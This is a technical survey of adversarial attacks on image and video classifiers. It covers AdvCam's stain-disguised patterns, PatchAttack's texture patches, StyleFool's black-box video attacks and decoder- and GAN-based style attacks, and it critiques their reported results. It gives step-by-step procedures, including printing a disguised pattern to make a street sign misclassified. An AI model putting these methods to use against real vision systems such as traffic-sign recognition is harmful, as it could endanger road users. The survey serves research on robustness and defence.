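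| Classifier's answer | Street sign | Barbershop | Mailbox | tAdv's loss | AdvCam's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign (before the attack) | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 9.21 | 9.10 |
| Barbershop (success) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.22 | −2.77 |
| Mailbox (wrong target) | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

AdvCam's loss is lowest in the last row, where the attack has failed, because the street sign's probability has dropped even further than in the successful case. tAdv's loss, by contrast, is lowest for the successful attack. AdvCam doesn't necessarily end up at a third class often, since the optimisation also raises the barbershop's score. But a low loss doesn't prove that the attack succeeded, so the attacker has to check the classifier's prediction. In their digital tests, Duan and colleagues raised the weight $\lambda$ in steps until the attack succeeded.

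After the classifier's prediction has changed, tAdv's loss flattens out near zero as the target's probability approaches 1. AdvCam's loss has no lower limit, and its gradient with respect to the two scores stays the same however far apart they are. This could give a printed pattern some margin for error, since printing and photographing may narrow the gap between the scores. It also means the adversarial loss keeps competing with the style loss after the attack has succeeded.

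### Training for changes of view

A pattern that fools the classifier in one photograph may stop working when the camera moves. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with expectation over transformation, a method that applies random transformations at every optimisation step and maximises the average log-probability of the target class. For flat images, the transformations included rotation, rescaling, shifts in position, brightness changes and random noise. In a simulated test on 1,000 images, the classifier gave the target class in an average of 96.4% of random views.

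AdvCam uses a similar set of transformations but replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\min_{x'}\left(L_{\text{style}}+L_{\text{content}}+L_{\text{smooth}}+\max_{T}\;\lambda L_{\text{adv}}\big(o+T(x')\big)\right).$$

$T$ is a random combination of rotation, resizing and colour shift, where the colour shift simulates changes in lighting. The background $o$ is a random photograph, and $o+T(x')$ is the transformed image placed on it. The maximum selects the view in which the attack does worst, so the optimiser works on improving the attack in that view.

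Suppose two candidate patterns for the street sign have the following adversarial losses in three views. A negative loss means the classifier assigns a higher probability to "barbershop" than to "street sign".

| Pattern | Straight on | From the left | In dim light | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| B | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.33 | −1 |

Pattern A has the lower average loss, although it fails in dim light. Pattern B beats the true class in all three views and has the lower maximum loss. The choice between average and maximum matters more for AdvCam than it would for tAdv, because AdvCam's loss can fall without limit. The average could keep improving through gains in the easy views while the attack still failed in the hard one.

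The maximum has drawbacks too. One extreme view, such as a sign turned too far to read, can dominate the optimisation, so the attacker has to restrict the transformations to realistic ones. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack generally has to change the image more to work across a wider range of transformations. A program also can't try every possible transformation, and Duan and colleagues don't state how many they sample at each step. If they sample only one, the maximum and the average are the same.

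AdvCam applies the transformations only to the adversarial loss. It measures style, content and smoothness on the untransformed image, so the optimisation doesn't penalise a stain that no longer looks like one from an angle or in different light. Athalye and colleagues instead measured both the adversarial loss and the visible change after the transformation.

Simulated transformations can also leave out physical effects. Eykholt and colleagues therefore included photographs of real signs taken from different distances and angles and in different light. They also added a term that penalises colours a printer can't reproduce. AdvCam has no such term, although its random colour shifts may make it less sensitive to printing errors.

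### From street sign to barbershop

One of Duan and colleagues' physical attacks turned a street sign into a "barbershop". Both are ImageNet classes. The attack went as follows:

1. Photograph the street sign with a smartphone, a Google Pixel 2.
2. Mark the region to change and choose a reference image of a stain.
3. Optimise the region on the computer. The style and smoothness losses make it look stained, the content loss can preserve what was there, and the adversarial loss raises "barbershop" above "street sign" under the simulated changes of view.
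4. Print the result on A3 or A4 paper and place it on the sign or in front of it.
5. Photograph the sign again with the same phone, from various angles and distances, and give the new photographs to the classifier.

In this grey-box test, the attacker did not have the classifier's exact gradients in the last step. Duan and colleagues made three versions of the sign with different stain styles, and report that the classifier labelled them "barbershop" with high confidence. They describe the patterns as smooth, natural and hard for people to detect.

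### What the physical tests measured

Besides the street sign, Duan and colleagues tested AdvCam in two other physical scenarios, where they compared it with Brown and colleagues' patch and with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD is a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts all the pixels it may change while keeping each one within a budget $\epsilon$ of its original value. Duan and colleagues tried budgets of 16, 32, 64 and 128 brightness steps out of 255.

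| Object | Disguise | Target class | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Wood texture | Street sign | The patch succeeded; PGD needed a budget of 128 |
| Jersey | Pikachu logo | Irish terrier | PGD failed even at 128 |
| Street sign | Three kinds of stain | Barbershop | None |

A budget of 128 lets PGD change a pixel by up to half the brightness range, which is easy to see. The tree example supports Duan and colleagues' argument that an attack that is nearly invisible in an image file may have to become conspicuous to work when photographed. But they don't say whether they also trained PGD on the simulated rotations and colour shifts. If they didn't, part of AdvCam's advantage may come from that training rather than from its use of style.

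Duan and colleagues took 20 photographs at various angles and distances. They define a physical success rate, based on the classifier's predictions for the new photographs, but never report one. They show only individual examples, so a reader can't know whether a pattern worked in 2 of the 20 photographs or in all of them. It is also unclear how many photographs PGD had to work in to count as successful on the tree, or how close it came to succeeding on the jersey.

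The missing rate matters because the success of physical attacks can vary widely from one object to another. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with adversarial surfaces and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier gave the attackers' chosen label to the turtle ("rifle") in 82% of photographs and to the baseball ("espresso") in 59%. It identified the turtle correctly in 2% and the baseball in 10%.

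Twenty photographs would also give only a rough estimate. Even if all 20 had succeeded and each were an independent test, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Photographs of one print in one place aren't fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

The examples show that AdvCam can survive printing and photographing. Each attack targeted a specific class, and an ordinary stain is very unlikely to make a classifier output "barbershop" by accident. Duan and colleagues also present the road-sign attack as a danger to self-driving cars, but the evidence for this is weaker because they tested a general-purpose classifier on phone photographs. A car's vision system has to find the sign in a wider scene first, and they leave attacks on such detectors to future work.

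### Hiding the pattern in the background

The region doesn't have to be on the object at all. Duan and colleagues give three digital examples:

- A changed price tag makes VGG-19 classify a revolver as toilet tissue.
- Flowers added behind a Blenheim spaniel make the classifier see a bearskin, the tall fur hat.
- Altered posters on a wall turn the minivan parked in front of it into a traffic light.

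In each case the object itself stays untouched, so a viewer who inspects the revolver or the dog will find nothing wrong.

According to Brown and colleagues, this probably works because an ImageNet classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick out the most salient one. A pattern that is more salient to the network than any real object can therefore determine the label from anywhere in the picture. As a control, they tested an ordinary picture of a toaster, which was much less effective than their patch.

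Background attacks are harder to carry out in front of a camera. Eykholt and colleagues kept their changes on the sign because the scene behind an object varies with the viewpoint. If the camera moves a few steps, a poster behind the minivan may end up beside it or out of the frame. AdvCam's training on random backgrounds doesn't solve this, because it prepares a pattern to work in front of changing scenery, while a poster has to work as the vehicle in front of it changes position. Duan and colleagues show the three background attacks only as image files, where the object and its surroundings stay in place.

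### Changing only the border

*Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification* (2018) describes an attack that adds a thin, plainly visible border around a picture or video and leaves everything inside unchanged. The border is universal, so the attacker computes it once and can then add it to any input.

Later border attacks alter the outer pixels of the photograph itself. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (2023) cites eye-tracking research that found that people tend to look at the centre of a scene, which would make changes near the edge less noticeable.

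*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied style transfer to the photograph's border. Its stealth loss is the difference between the deep features of the altered border and those of the original. AdvCam copies the style of a separate picture, but this attack copies the style of the original border, so a border that shows grass should still look like grass after the change. The attacker doesn't need to find a plausible stain or logo, but can't choose the disguise either.

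For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy, as tAdv does. For untargeted attacks, they combine a margin loss with Leaky ReLU. The margin loss measures how far the true class's score is above the highest score of any other class. Leaky ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, such as 0.01. A lead of 3 for the true class would therefore give a loss of 3, but a deficit of 3 would give a loss of only −0.03. Unlike AdvCam's targeted loss, this loss would have much less influence once the classifier errs, which leaves the optimiser free to improve the border's appearance.

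Zhang and colleagues report that their altered images had 8.8% higher structural similarity to the originals than images from the best earlier border attack. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images, so a higher score suggests a better disguise but doesn't show that people are less likely to notice the changes. Against classifiers hardened by adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, their attack succeeded about four times as often as the earlier one. That could mean a rise from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 80%, which would pose very different threats to a defended classifier.

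## Can a texture attack work without the classifier's gradients?

tAdv and AdvCam both need the classifier's weights to calculate how each pixel affects its output. An attacker facing an online image-recognition service usually doesn't have them. They can only submit an image and read the result, which may be a score for every class, the top class with its score, or just a label. Each submission is a query, and queries cost time and often money.

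An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can search for an adversarial image by keeping the changes that move a score in the right direction. The search is difficult because images have so many pixels. A 224 × 224 colour image contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so testing each value separately would take over 150,000 queries to get the gradient for one step of optimisation.

Texture attacks have reduced the number of queries to the classifier in two ways. PatchAttack searches only over which ready-made texture to paste onto the photograph and where to paste it. StyleFool, an attack on video classifiers, still searches over pixels but changes the clip's style first, which shortens the search.

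### PatchAttack's texture dictionary

Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, prepared 30,000 textures in advance, 30 for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The textures for a class such as "lionfish" take four steps:

1. Run VGG-19 on training photographs of lionfish and mask out the irrelevant areas. Grad-CAM, a method that maps which parts of an image most influence a class's score, identifies them.
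2. Compute the Gram matrices of each masked photograph in four layers and join them into one long vector.
3. Sort the vectors into 30 clusters of similar ones and take the average of each cluster.
4. Turn each average into a picture with Gatys and colleagues' texture synthesis, run for 10,000 steps.

The last step needs VGG-19's gradients but nothing from the target model, and the attacker can reuse the finished dictionary on any photograph.

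### Choosing and placing the patches

Each patch is a square of fixed size, and the attacker chooses five numbers for it: two for its position in the photograph, one for the choice of texture from the target class's 30, and two for where to cut the patch from that texture. This is a far smaller search than one over pixels, because a patch covering 4% of a 224 × 224 pixel image has about 6,000 colour values.

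A small policy network makes the choices. It consists of an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time, followed by a fully connected layer. At each step it outputs a probability for every possible value of the next number, given the numbers already chosen, and the program samples one. The program then pastes the patch, queries the classifier and computes a reward:

$$r=\begin{cases}\ln p_t & \text{(targeted)}\\ \ln(1-p_y) & \text{(untargeted)}\end{cases}$$

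Here $p_t$ is the classifier's probability for the target class and $p_y$ is its probability for the true class. The policy network learns by minimising $-r\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability it assigned to the sampled choices. This requires the policy network's gradients but only the classifier's output.

Yang and colleagues also subtract a baseline from the reward. Suppose three sampled patches give the target class probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, which correspond to rewards of −6.9, −4.6 and −2.3. Because these rewards are all negative, the loss as written would make all three choices less likely. Subtracting the average of −4.6 gives −2.3, 0 and 2.3, so training favours the third patch and discourages the first.

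If one patch isn't enough, the attacker trains a new policy network to add another to the patched photograph, and repeats this until the attack succeeds or reaches a maximum number of patches.

### Success, area and queries

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing up to 10,000 queries per photograph for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. They compared it with an earlier attack by Fawzi and Frossard (2016), which places grey rectangles by random sampling, and with their own variant that uses reinforcement learning to place plain coloured rectangles. The table gives the results on ResNet-50.

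| Goal | Patches | Success | Area covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | Grey, random sampling | 99.6% | 18.05% | 10,000 |
| Any wrong class | Plain coloured | 100% | 5.41% | 9,681 |
| Any wrong class | Up to 8 textured, 2% each | 99.7% | 3.10% | 983 |
| Chosen class | Grey, random sampling | 23.2% | 71.54% | 50,000 |
| Chosen class | Plain coloured | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
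| Chosen class | Up to 10 textured, 2% each | 97.6% | 7.80% | 15,728 |
| Chosen class | Up to 10 textured, 4% each | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |
| Chosen class | Up to 10 textured, 10% each | 100% | 15.36% | 3,747 |

Results on DenseNet-121, ResNeXt-50 and MobileNet-V2 were similar. Larger patches save queries but cover more of the photograph.

The untargeted rates include photographs that ResNet-50 already misclassified without any patches. The model classified 728 of the 1,000 correctly before the textured attack and 3 afterwards, so the attack succeeded on 725 of 728, or 99.6%. The correction is small here but could matter more for the other two columns, because photographs that were already misclassified need little or no work and would lower the averages if Yang and colleagues included them.

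Plain patches work well when the attacker will accept any wrong class, but they rarely produce a chosen one. Yang and colleagues explain that a plain rectangle can hide part of the object but adds no evidence for another class, whereas a patch of lionfish texture adds evidence for the lionfish class.

They also tested how much the dictionary and reinforcement learning each contribute to the improvement. With random sampling over the same textures, up to ten 4% patches reached the chosen class 99.8% of the time, but took 14,345 queries, compared with 8,643 with reinforcement learning. The dictionary therefore accounts for the high targeted success rate, and reinforcement learning reduces the number of queries by about 40%.

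### Does the attack show that classifiers rely on texture?

PatchAttack provides better evidence than tAdv that classifiers rely on texture. tAdv can adjust every pixel using the classifier's gradients, and it reached the target class just as often with a random reference image. PatchAttack can't adjust the pixels of its textures, so the textures themselves have to move the classifier toward the target class.

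One of Yang and colleagues' tests complicates this conclusion. They attacked a network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on photographs with randomised textures to make it rely on shape. With up to ten 4% patches, the attack still made the network predict the chosen class every time, covering 10.31% of the image, about the same area as on ResNet-50. Either that network still relies heavily on texture, or the dictionary contains more than texture. The second explanation is plausible, since a lionfish "texture" from VGG-19's deeper layers may include recognisable pieces of the fish.

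Training against small pixel changes didn't stop the attack either. Yang and colleagues tested a ResNet-152 with feature denoising, a defence that filters noise out of the network's feature maps during adversarial training. They cite results in which this network kept 45.5% accuracy under 100 steps of white-box PGD. Textured patches reduced its accuracy from 61.6% to below 2%, with fewer than 1,000 queries on average. Plain coloured patches reduced it to zero while covering just 0.48% of the image, so an untargeted attack on this network doesn't need texture.

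### Independent tests of PatchAttack

*Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) surveyed PatchAttack along with 19 other black-box attacks. It did not retest PatchAttack and repeats the success rates and query counts that Yang and colleagues reported, so its figures are not a replication.

Success rates are hard to compare because attacks don't all have to meet the same conditions. Every attack must make the classifier err, but some must also stay within a query limit, keep the altered image within a set distance of the original, or both. Mahmood and colleagues list PatchAttack as needing only to cause an error, although Yang and colleagues did limit its queries. PatchAttack's 99.7% success rate doesn't show that it is stronger than Square Attack, which adds random squares of colour and scored 92.2% in one test, because Square Attack also had to keep its changes within a fixed $L_2$ distance.

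*Sparse-RS* (2020) reports a new test on 500 ImageNet photographs with the same query limits. Each attack could change only one small patch, 20 pixels square for untargeted attacks and 40 pixels square for targeted ones, or 0.8% and 3.2% of an image 224 pixels square. The paper's own attack, Patch-RS, uses random squares of colour instead of textures. It tries them inside the patch, moves the patch around, and keeps whatever helps.

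| Attack | Untargeted, VGG | Untargeted, ResNet | Targeted, VGG | Targeted, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack | 46.1% | 49.0% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| White-box patch attack | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |

These results are consistent with those of Yang and colleagues, whose attack could use several patches and covered two to five times as much of the image in targeted attacks. But they show that PatchAttack's near-perfect success depends on that extra area. The white-box attack shows that one small patch is usually enough if it has the right pixels. A ready-made texture rarely does, and a search over plain colours finds better ones within the same query limit.

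### How StyleFool prepares a video

*StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) attacks classifiers that name the action in a short video, such as "archery" or "haircut". The attacker sees only the top class and its score. The attacker must also search a larger space than for a photograph, because a 16-frame clip has 16 times as many pixel values as one frame.

StyleFool first selects a style image, its term for the reference image. It reduces the clip's first frame and each candidate image to three main colours, then sums the distances between the two sets. Candidates with a low total should change the clip's colours least. However, the printed formula compares every colour in one set with every colour in the other, so an identical palette doesn't get the lowest total. If the clip's colours lie at 0, 5 and 10 on a single scale, a candidate with the same colours scores 40, while one with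 all three at 5 scores 30. The rule therefore favours images with colours near the middle of the clip's palette.

For a targeted attack, the style image comes from a video of the target class, and StyleFool also checks how strongly the classifier associates it with that class. It repeats the image to make a motionless clip and submits it. The image's score is the classifier's confidence if the top class is the target, and zero otherwise. StyleFool then picks the candidate with the lowest value of

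$$\text{colour distance}+\mu\,(1-\text{target score}),$$

where $\mu$ sets the importance of the target score. On one classifier, this selection took about 300 queries, or 0.45% of the total.

The next stage transfers the chosen style to the whole clip without querying the classifier. It uses style, content and smoothness losses computed on every frame, plus a temporal loss that reduces flicker. For the temporal loss, the method estimates how objects move between two frames, shifts the first frame to match, and penalises any remaining difference from the second.

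### Why style transfer shortens the search

StyleFool searches for a pixel perturbation only after this step. It adds a pattern of random noise to the clip and queries the classifier, then subtracts the same pattern and queries again. The difference between the two scores indicates whether the pattern helps. StyleFool averages over many patterns to estimate the gradient, which it uses to run PGD.

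In an untargeted attack, the search starts from the stylised clip. Style transfer has often already reduced the classifier's confidence in the true class, so a small perturbation may be enough to change its prediction. Stylisation alone fooled the classifier C3D on over half of the clips from UCF-101, a video dataset covering 101 kinds of action.

A targeted search runs in the opposite direction. While the classifier's top class for a clip is "haircut", the attacker can't see whether "archery" is becoming more likely. StyleFool therefore starts with the archery video that supplied the style image and gradually moves it towards the stylised haircut clip, keeping "archery" as the top class. It stops when every pixel value is within 0.05 of the stylised clip on a scale from 0 to 1. Style transfer shortens the search by bringing the haircut clip closer to the boundary between the two classes.

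The attack uses most of its queries on the last part of this route. Stopping at a distance of 0.20 instead of 0.05 cut the average on C3D from 65,066 queries to 6,553, but it could leave the archery video visible on top of the haircut clip.

### StyleFool's results against other attacks

Cao and colleagues compared StyleFool with three attacks that keep their pixel changes small. One is a video version of an attack by Ilyas and colleagues (2018), which uses the same search as StyleFool but no style transfer. V-BAD estimates gradients separately for patches of the video, and H-Opt changes only important regions of selected frames. The table shows results for 100 UCF-101 clips on C3D, a 2015 model, with a limit of 300,000 queries.

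| Attack | Targeted success | Average queries, targeted | Average queries, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 62% | over 209,847 | 24,202 |
| V-BAD | 85% | over 117,053 | 12,646 |
| H-Opt | 60% | over 228,867 | 19,131 |
| StyleFool | 100% | 65,066 | 3,811 |

All four attacks had a 100% success rate in the untargeted setting. Across two datasets and two classifiers, StyleFool needed on average 43% fewer queries than V-BAD for targeted attacks and 53% fewer for untargeted ones.

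The comparison with Ilyas and colleagues' attack comes closest to isolating the effect of style transfer, but that attack has to stay close to the original clip, while StyleFool only has to stay close to the stylised clip, which may differ a great deal from the original. StyleFool therefore needs fewer queries partly because it is allowed to make larger changes.

It is also unclear how much carefully choosing the style image helps a targeted attack. In a smaller test with 25 UCF-101 clips, attacks using a random style image needed 52,285 queries on average. Choosing by colour alone took 77,642, choosing by target score alone took 55,534, and combining the two took 44,096. The order was the same on HMDB-51, a second video dataset. Each rule alone did worse than random choice, and the combination saved only about 15%. These differences could be partly luck, because the test used so few clips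 and individual attacks took anywhere from about a hundred queries to over 250,000. The colour rule did help untargeted attacks, where it reduced queries by 21% to 24%.

### Styling only part of the frame

Styling a whole video frame can give people green skin, so *LocalStyleFool* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2024) styles only selected regions. It divides the first frame into objects and surfaces with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation program, and ranks the regions by size and by their influence on a ResNet-50 that the attacker runs locally. Each selected region takes its style from a corresponding region of another video. In a targeted attack, that video belongs to the target class. A tracking program follows the regions through the clip. The query-based search is the same as in StyleFool.

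Cao and colleagues report 100% success for both versions on three datasets, with similar numbers of queries. On C3D and UCF-101, for example, targeted attacks averaged 70,425 queries with the regional version and 73,104 with StyleFool. The regional version needed fewer queries in seven of the twelve comparisons. Leaving part of the frame unstyled therefore doesn't seem to require more queries.

Before any pixel search, the stylised clip alone succeeded in an average of about 53% of untargeted attacks but only about 8% of targeted ones. The highest untargeted rate, 81.3%, was on the classifier R3D with the Kinetics-700 dataset. R3D correctly classifies only 63.1% of unaltered clips in that dataset, so the attack's success rate may be inflated if the sample included clips that R3D already misclassified.

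The 8% figure reflects the main difference between StyleFool and PatchAttack. PatchAttack's pasted textures are plainly visible, and they are enough by themselves to make the classifier output the chosen class. In a targeted StyleFool attack, style alone seldom does this, so an ordinary pixel perturbation has to complete the attack.

Attacks that use visible patches need far fewer queries. Cao and colleagues also tested STDE, which pastes pieces of other videos onto the clip. It needed an average of 2,910 queries for a targeted attack on C3D with UCF-101, about one twenty-fourth as many as LocalStyleFool, but its patches sometimes covered the action the video was meant to show.

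## What changes when style is edited through a decoder or a generative model?

tAdv, AdvCam and StyleFool all adjust pixels until an image's feature statistics move towards those of a reference image. An attacker can also edit the statistics directly. As in Huang and Belongie's style transfer, an encoder turns the photograph into features and a trained decoder turns the edited features back into an image. For a photograph 224 pixels square, this replaces a search over 150,528 pixel values with one over about a thousand style values. The decoder has learned to produce natural-looking images, so it also does much of the work of AdvCam's content and smoothness losses.

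### Feature Space Attack

*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes style as AdaIN does, by the mean and standard deviation of each channel. For ImageNet photographs, the encoder is VGG-19 up to the layer relu4_1, which tAdv calls R41. This layer has 512 channels, so the attacker can change 1,024 numbers. For the much smaller images of CIFAR-10 (ten classes of objects and animals) and SVHN (house numbers), the encoder stops at relu2_1.

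The decoder learns from pairs of training photographs of the same class. The encoder extracts features from both, AdaIN gives one the style of the other, and the decoder turns the result into an image. A content loss compares the encoded features of that image with the features the decoder received. A style loss compares the image's channel statistics with those of the photograph that supplied the style. Xu and colleagues assume that two photographs of the same class share their content and differ only in style. This is a rough assumption, since two backpacks can also differ in shape, position and background.

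During the attack, the encoder and decoder stay fixed. In the default version, feature augmentation, the attacker rescales each channel's mean and standard deviation separately. If $B_{kc}$ is the value of channel $c$ at position $k$ and $\mu_c$ is the channel's mean, the edited value is

$$B'_{kc}=e^{\tau^\sigma_c}\left(B_{kc}-\mu_c\right)+e^{\tau^\mu_c}\mu_c,\qquad |\tau^\sigma_c|,\,|\tau^\mu_c|\le\epsilon.$$

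For untargeted attacks, $\epsilon$ is $\ln 1.5$, so each statistic can range from two thirds to one and a half times its original value. For targeted attacks, $\epsilon$ is $\ln 2$, so the range is from half to double.

The channel $(1,0,1,0)$ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Multiplying both statistics by 1.5 gives $(1.5,0,1.5,0)$. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.5 and the mean by two thirds gives about $(1.08,-0.42,1.08,-0.42)$. No image has this second set of features, because relu4_1 sets negative values to zero. Xu and colleagues recognise that the decoder can't reproduce every style change accurately, so alongside the adversarial loss they minimise the difference between the edited features and the features VGG-19 extracts from the decoded image.

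The other version, feature interpolation, starts from a set of prototype images that the attacker chooses. Each new channel mean and standard deviation is a weighted average of the prototypes' values, and the optimiser searches only for the weights. Choosing the prototypes gives the attacker some control over how the result looks, as choosing a reference image does in AdvCam. Xu and colleagues report that the two versions perform similarly.

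### Success and defended models

On an undefended ResNet-50, Feature Space Attack succeeded every time. To judge image quality, Xu and colleagues showed 110 people pairs of an original image and its altered version, each for three seconds, and asked which was more realistic. Averaged across several attack strengths, people chose the altered image 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

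The next table gives the accuracy of four defended classifiers. Three use forms of adversarial training, and the fourth, PixelDP, certifies a bound on the pixel changes that each prediction can withstand.

| Defence | Dataset | Unaltered images | Decoder alone | PGD | Feature Space Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | SVHN | 84.84% | 84.81% | 52.84% | 2.56% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 77.84% | 77.35% | 41.43% | 7.05% |
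| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.97% | 84.01% | 54.02% | 8.64% |
| PixelDP | CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 50.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |

Like PatchAttack, the attack defeated feature denoising. On ImageNet, it reduced the accuracy of a network with this defence to 1.25%, compared with 12.50% for PGD.

The "decoder alone" column covers images that were encoded and decoded without any change of style. Accuracy hardly fell, so the decoder's reconstruction errors don't explain the attack's success. It is unclear how many of the errors the optimisation caused, because measuring that would require a full stylisation baseline, with random changes to the statistics within the same range.

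These defences protect against small pixel changes, so the results show a gap in their coverage rather than a failure at their intended task. Xu and colleagues make the same point and use the tests to argue for new defences. Their own defence had limited success. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier on Feature Space examples reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 73.3%, whereas training on PGD examples reduced PGD's from 99.6% to 44.2%.

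A classifier trained on examples from Bhattad and colleagues' texture attack still misclassified 95.7% of Feature Space Attack examples, and one trained on Feature Space examples misclassified 92.7% of the texture examples. Both attacks edit style, but they seem to exploit largely different weaknesses.

### Does a bound on the statistics limit what people see?

Xu and colleagues object that Bhattad and colleagues' attacks have no defined limit, which makes it hard to avoid unrealistic images. This is a fair criticism of tAdv, whose main restraint is a small number of optimisation steps. Feature Space Attack has an explicit limit, $\epsilon$, which another researcher can reproduce. But the human study doesn't show that this limit makes its images look better than tAdv's, because it compared them with images from Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack instead. People preferred the Feature Space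 images in 67% of those choices.

The limit works by multiplication, so a channel that is inactive everywhere in the photograph stays inactive. The augmentation attack can therefore strengthen or weaken features that are already there, but it can't directly activate an absent one.

Limiting each channel's change to a fixed factor can still allow obvious changes to the image. Suppose the encoder's channels were red, green and blue, and the photograph showed a plain grey wall with a value of 0.5 in each. A factor of 1.5 would let the attacker raise red to 0.75 and lower green and blue to 0.33, turning the wall a dull red. VGG-19's channels are far more abstract than colours, so the same factor may cause an invisible change in one channel and a conspicuous change in another, and all 512 channels can change at once.

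In Xu and colleagues' measurements on the ImageNet network with feature denoising, the different distances are only loosely related. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacks are untargeted.

| Image | Largest pixel change | $L_2$ distance in pixels | $L_2$ distance in features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.03 | 9.24 | 227 |
| Decoder alone | 0.88 | 44.67 | 214 |
| Feature Space Attack | 0.86 | 54.89 | 236 |

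With every style factor set to 1, the decoder already changes at least one pixel by 88% of the brightness range. A bound on the style factors doesn't limit this error. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, an $L_2$ distance of 44.67 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 29 brightness steps out of 255, compared with 36 for the complete attack and 6 for PGD.

The feature distance is no better as a guide to appearance. PGD and Feature Space Attack move the features about equally far, although their pixel distances differ by a factor of six. (Xu and colleagues remove each channel's mean and standard deviation before measuring, so this column reflects changes to content.)

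The two statistics describe more than style. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, changing only the means mainly affected the background and overall colour tone, while changing only the standard deviations affected the object's shape. How natural the images look therefore depends on the decoder as well as on $\epsilon$, and the attacker still has to check them by eye.

### Learning the look of damaged signs

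Feature Space Attack's decoder learns from ordinary photographs. The generator in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* learns one kind of change, the damage that weather and age do to traffic signs. Its training set has 2,272 photographs of damaged signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones, with no other labels.

The attack uses StarGAN-v2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic output. The generator in this attack takes an image of a sign and a style code, a list of numbers that describes the damage, and applies the code through AdaIN. Another network turns random noise into new damage codes, so the attacker doesn't need a reference image for each sign. Additional loss terms encourage varied damage and preserve the sign's content. One of them trains the generator to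 recover the original sign from the damaged version.

The attacker then searches for a code that fools the sign classifier, using only its scores:

1. Draw a random damage code $s$ and generate a damaged sign.
2. Set the search strength $\alpha$ to 0.1 and sample 30 new codes, letting each entry of the code vary by up to $\alpha$ times its own size.
3. Generate a sign from each code and submit it to the classifier.
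4. Stop if the predicted class changes. Otherwise keep the code that lowered the classifier's confidence most, raise $\alpha$ by 0.1 and sample again around that code, up to a strength of 1.5.

The search takes at most 15 rounds of 30 images, or 450 queries, plus one for the starting image. Its limit is looser than Feature Space Attack's. At a strength of 1.5, a code entry of 0.4 can take any value from −0.2 to 1.0, and the changes can accumulate because each round starts from the best code so far. The result keeps looking like damage mostly because of the generator's training.

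### Success on signs, in print and on unseen models

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* tested the attack on 309 images in ten classes from GTSRB-HQ, a set of clear photographs from a German traffic-sign collection. The table shows untargeted attack success averaged over eight classifiers (five convolutional networks and three transformers). For unseen models, it gives the lowest and highest averages across the eight surrogate models.

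| Attack | What it adds | Same model | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLaser | Laser beam | 59.74% | 12–27% |
| AdvShadow | Shadow | 73.47% | 18–26% |
| RFLA | Reflected light | 85.36% | 23–29% |
| *Adversarial Wear and Tear* | Damage | 93.32% | 28–41% |

The attack's success rate was highest on ResNet-18 (99.68%) and lowest on the transformer ViT-B (83.80%). Its success rate on unseen models was much lower, but still higher than that of competing attacks for every surrogate. On a mixed dataset of 14 sign classes, its average success rates on unseen models were higher, at 45% to 64%.

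AdvCam is missing from the comparison because it needs a reference image for each sign and has no set rule for choosing one. The results table includes unaltered signs but no randomly damaged ones, so the success rates have no stylisation baseline. In a separate test, a classifier trained without simulated damage correctly identified 90.1% of real damaged signs, so ordinary wear causes an error rate of about 10%, which can serve as a rough baseline. The search for misleading damage probably accounts for most of the attack's success above that rate.

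The same test offers some evidence that the generated damage is realistic. Adding it to the training images raised accuracy on real damaged signs to 95.4%, compared with 93.4% from adding standard simulated corruptions.

There is much less evidence from printed images. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* printed a clean and an altered 50 km/h sign, then photographed them indoors and outdoors with an iPhone 11 at several distances and angles. It shows examples in which the classifier misread the altered sign, but gives no success rate. The paper also argues that wear builds up gradually and lasts until somebody repairs the sign. That is true of natural damage, but the altered pattern comes from a search for a code that fools a classifier, so an attacker would have to print or paint it.

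### Getting the style from a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To create an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also take a written prompt that steers the result.

The simplest use of a generative model in a style attack is to produce the reference image. In *Diffusion Attack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) give Stable Diffusion a prompt such as "a summer night filled with stars", then attack the classifier Inception-v3 with much the same losses as AdvCam. With the starry style, the classifier labeled a T-shirt an "umbrella" with 96.05% confidence. With a black-and-white gradient, it labeled a backpack a "zebra" with 93.59% confidence, though the style itself may have helped in that case.

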